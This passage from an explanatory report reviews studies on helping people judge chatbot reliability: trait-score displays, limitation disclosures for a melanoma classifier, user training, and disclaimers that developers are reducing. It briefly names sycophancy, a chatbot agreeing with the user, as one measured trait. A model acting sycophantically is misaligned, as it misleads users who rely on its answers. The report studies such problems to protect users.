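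In a test with 246 people, those who saw the scores were about a third of a standard deviation better at predicting and judging the chatbot's traits than those who saw none. They were also less overconfident about their predictions. Scores that updated throughout the conversation helped more than a fixed display.

Accuracy isn't one of the six traits, and the study didn't test whether people could tell right answers from wrong ones. A high sycophancy score might give a user reason to doubt an answer that agrees with her, but a model can get a birthday wrong without being sycophantic.

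### Telling users what a system can't do

Ventura and colleagues tested whether telling people about a system's limitations helps them judge it. The system was an image classifier, not a language model, and it estimated whether a skin lesion was melanoma. In October 2025, 418 people in the United Kingdom each rated 15 of its predictions after one of five introductions. One introduction showed that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph of a lesion could greatly change the prediction.

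Only that introduction reliably brought people's trust closer to the classifier's performance, and only when they rated individual predictions, not the system as a whole. People didn't get better at matching their trust to its performance over the 15 cases. The cases they happened to see affected their ratings much more than the introduction did. The study measured ratings, not whether people followed the predictions, so it doesn't show whether the introduction would pass the test. A chatbot's limitations are also harder to demonstrate with one example, because its errors vary much more between topics.

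Longer training may teach users more. Students who took the workshop in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* accepted suggested prompts for a language model about 15 percentage points less often than other students, and the paper reports that they judged the model's answers more accurately. But training doesn't always protect users from wrong answers. Doctors with 20 hours of training still did worse when ChatGPT-4o gave them faulty advice.

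### Remedies outside the laboratory

Researchers have tested most of these remedies on paid online participants in sessions of about ten to fifteen minutes. One exception is a classroom study, cited by Bo and colleagues, in which a persistent disclaimer reduced students' reliance on a model's incorrect guidance. Many products already include links, but browsing records collected by Pew Research Center suggest that people hardly ever open them. The trial in which doctors saw traffic-light ratings of ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations used written cases, not patients.

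Developers also have reasons not to adopt some remedies. All three remedies that Bo and colleagues tested made people rate the advice as less helpful. EMARKETER's *Chatbots scale back their medical advice warnings* reports that tools such as ChatGPT are giving fewer medical disclaimers.

Participants in Bo and colleagues' study saw the disclaimer four times. Someone who uses a chatbot every day may see it thousands of times and learn to ignore it. The researchers suggest showing a warning only when errors are especially likely. To do that, a developer needs a signal that separates likely errors from right answers. Matching an answer's wording to how likely it is to be right requires the same kind of signal.
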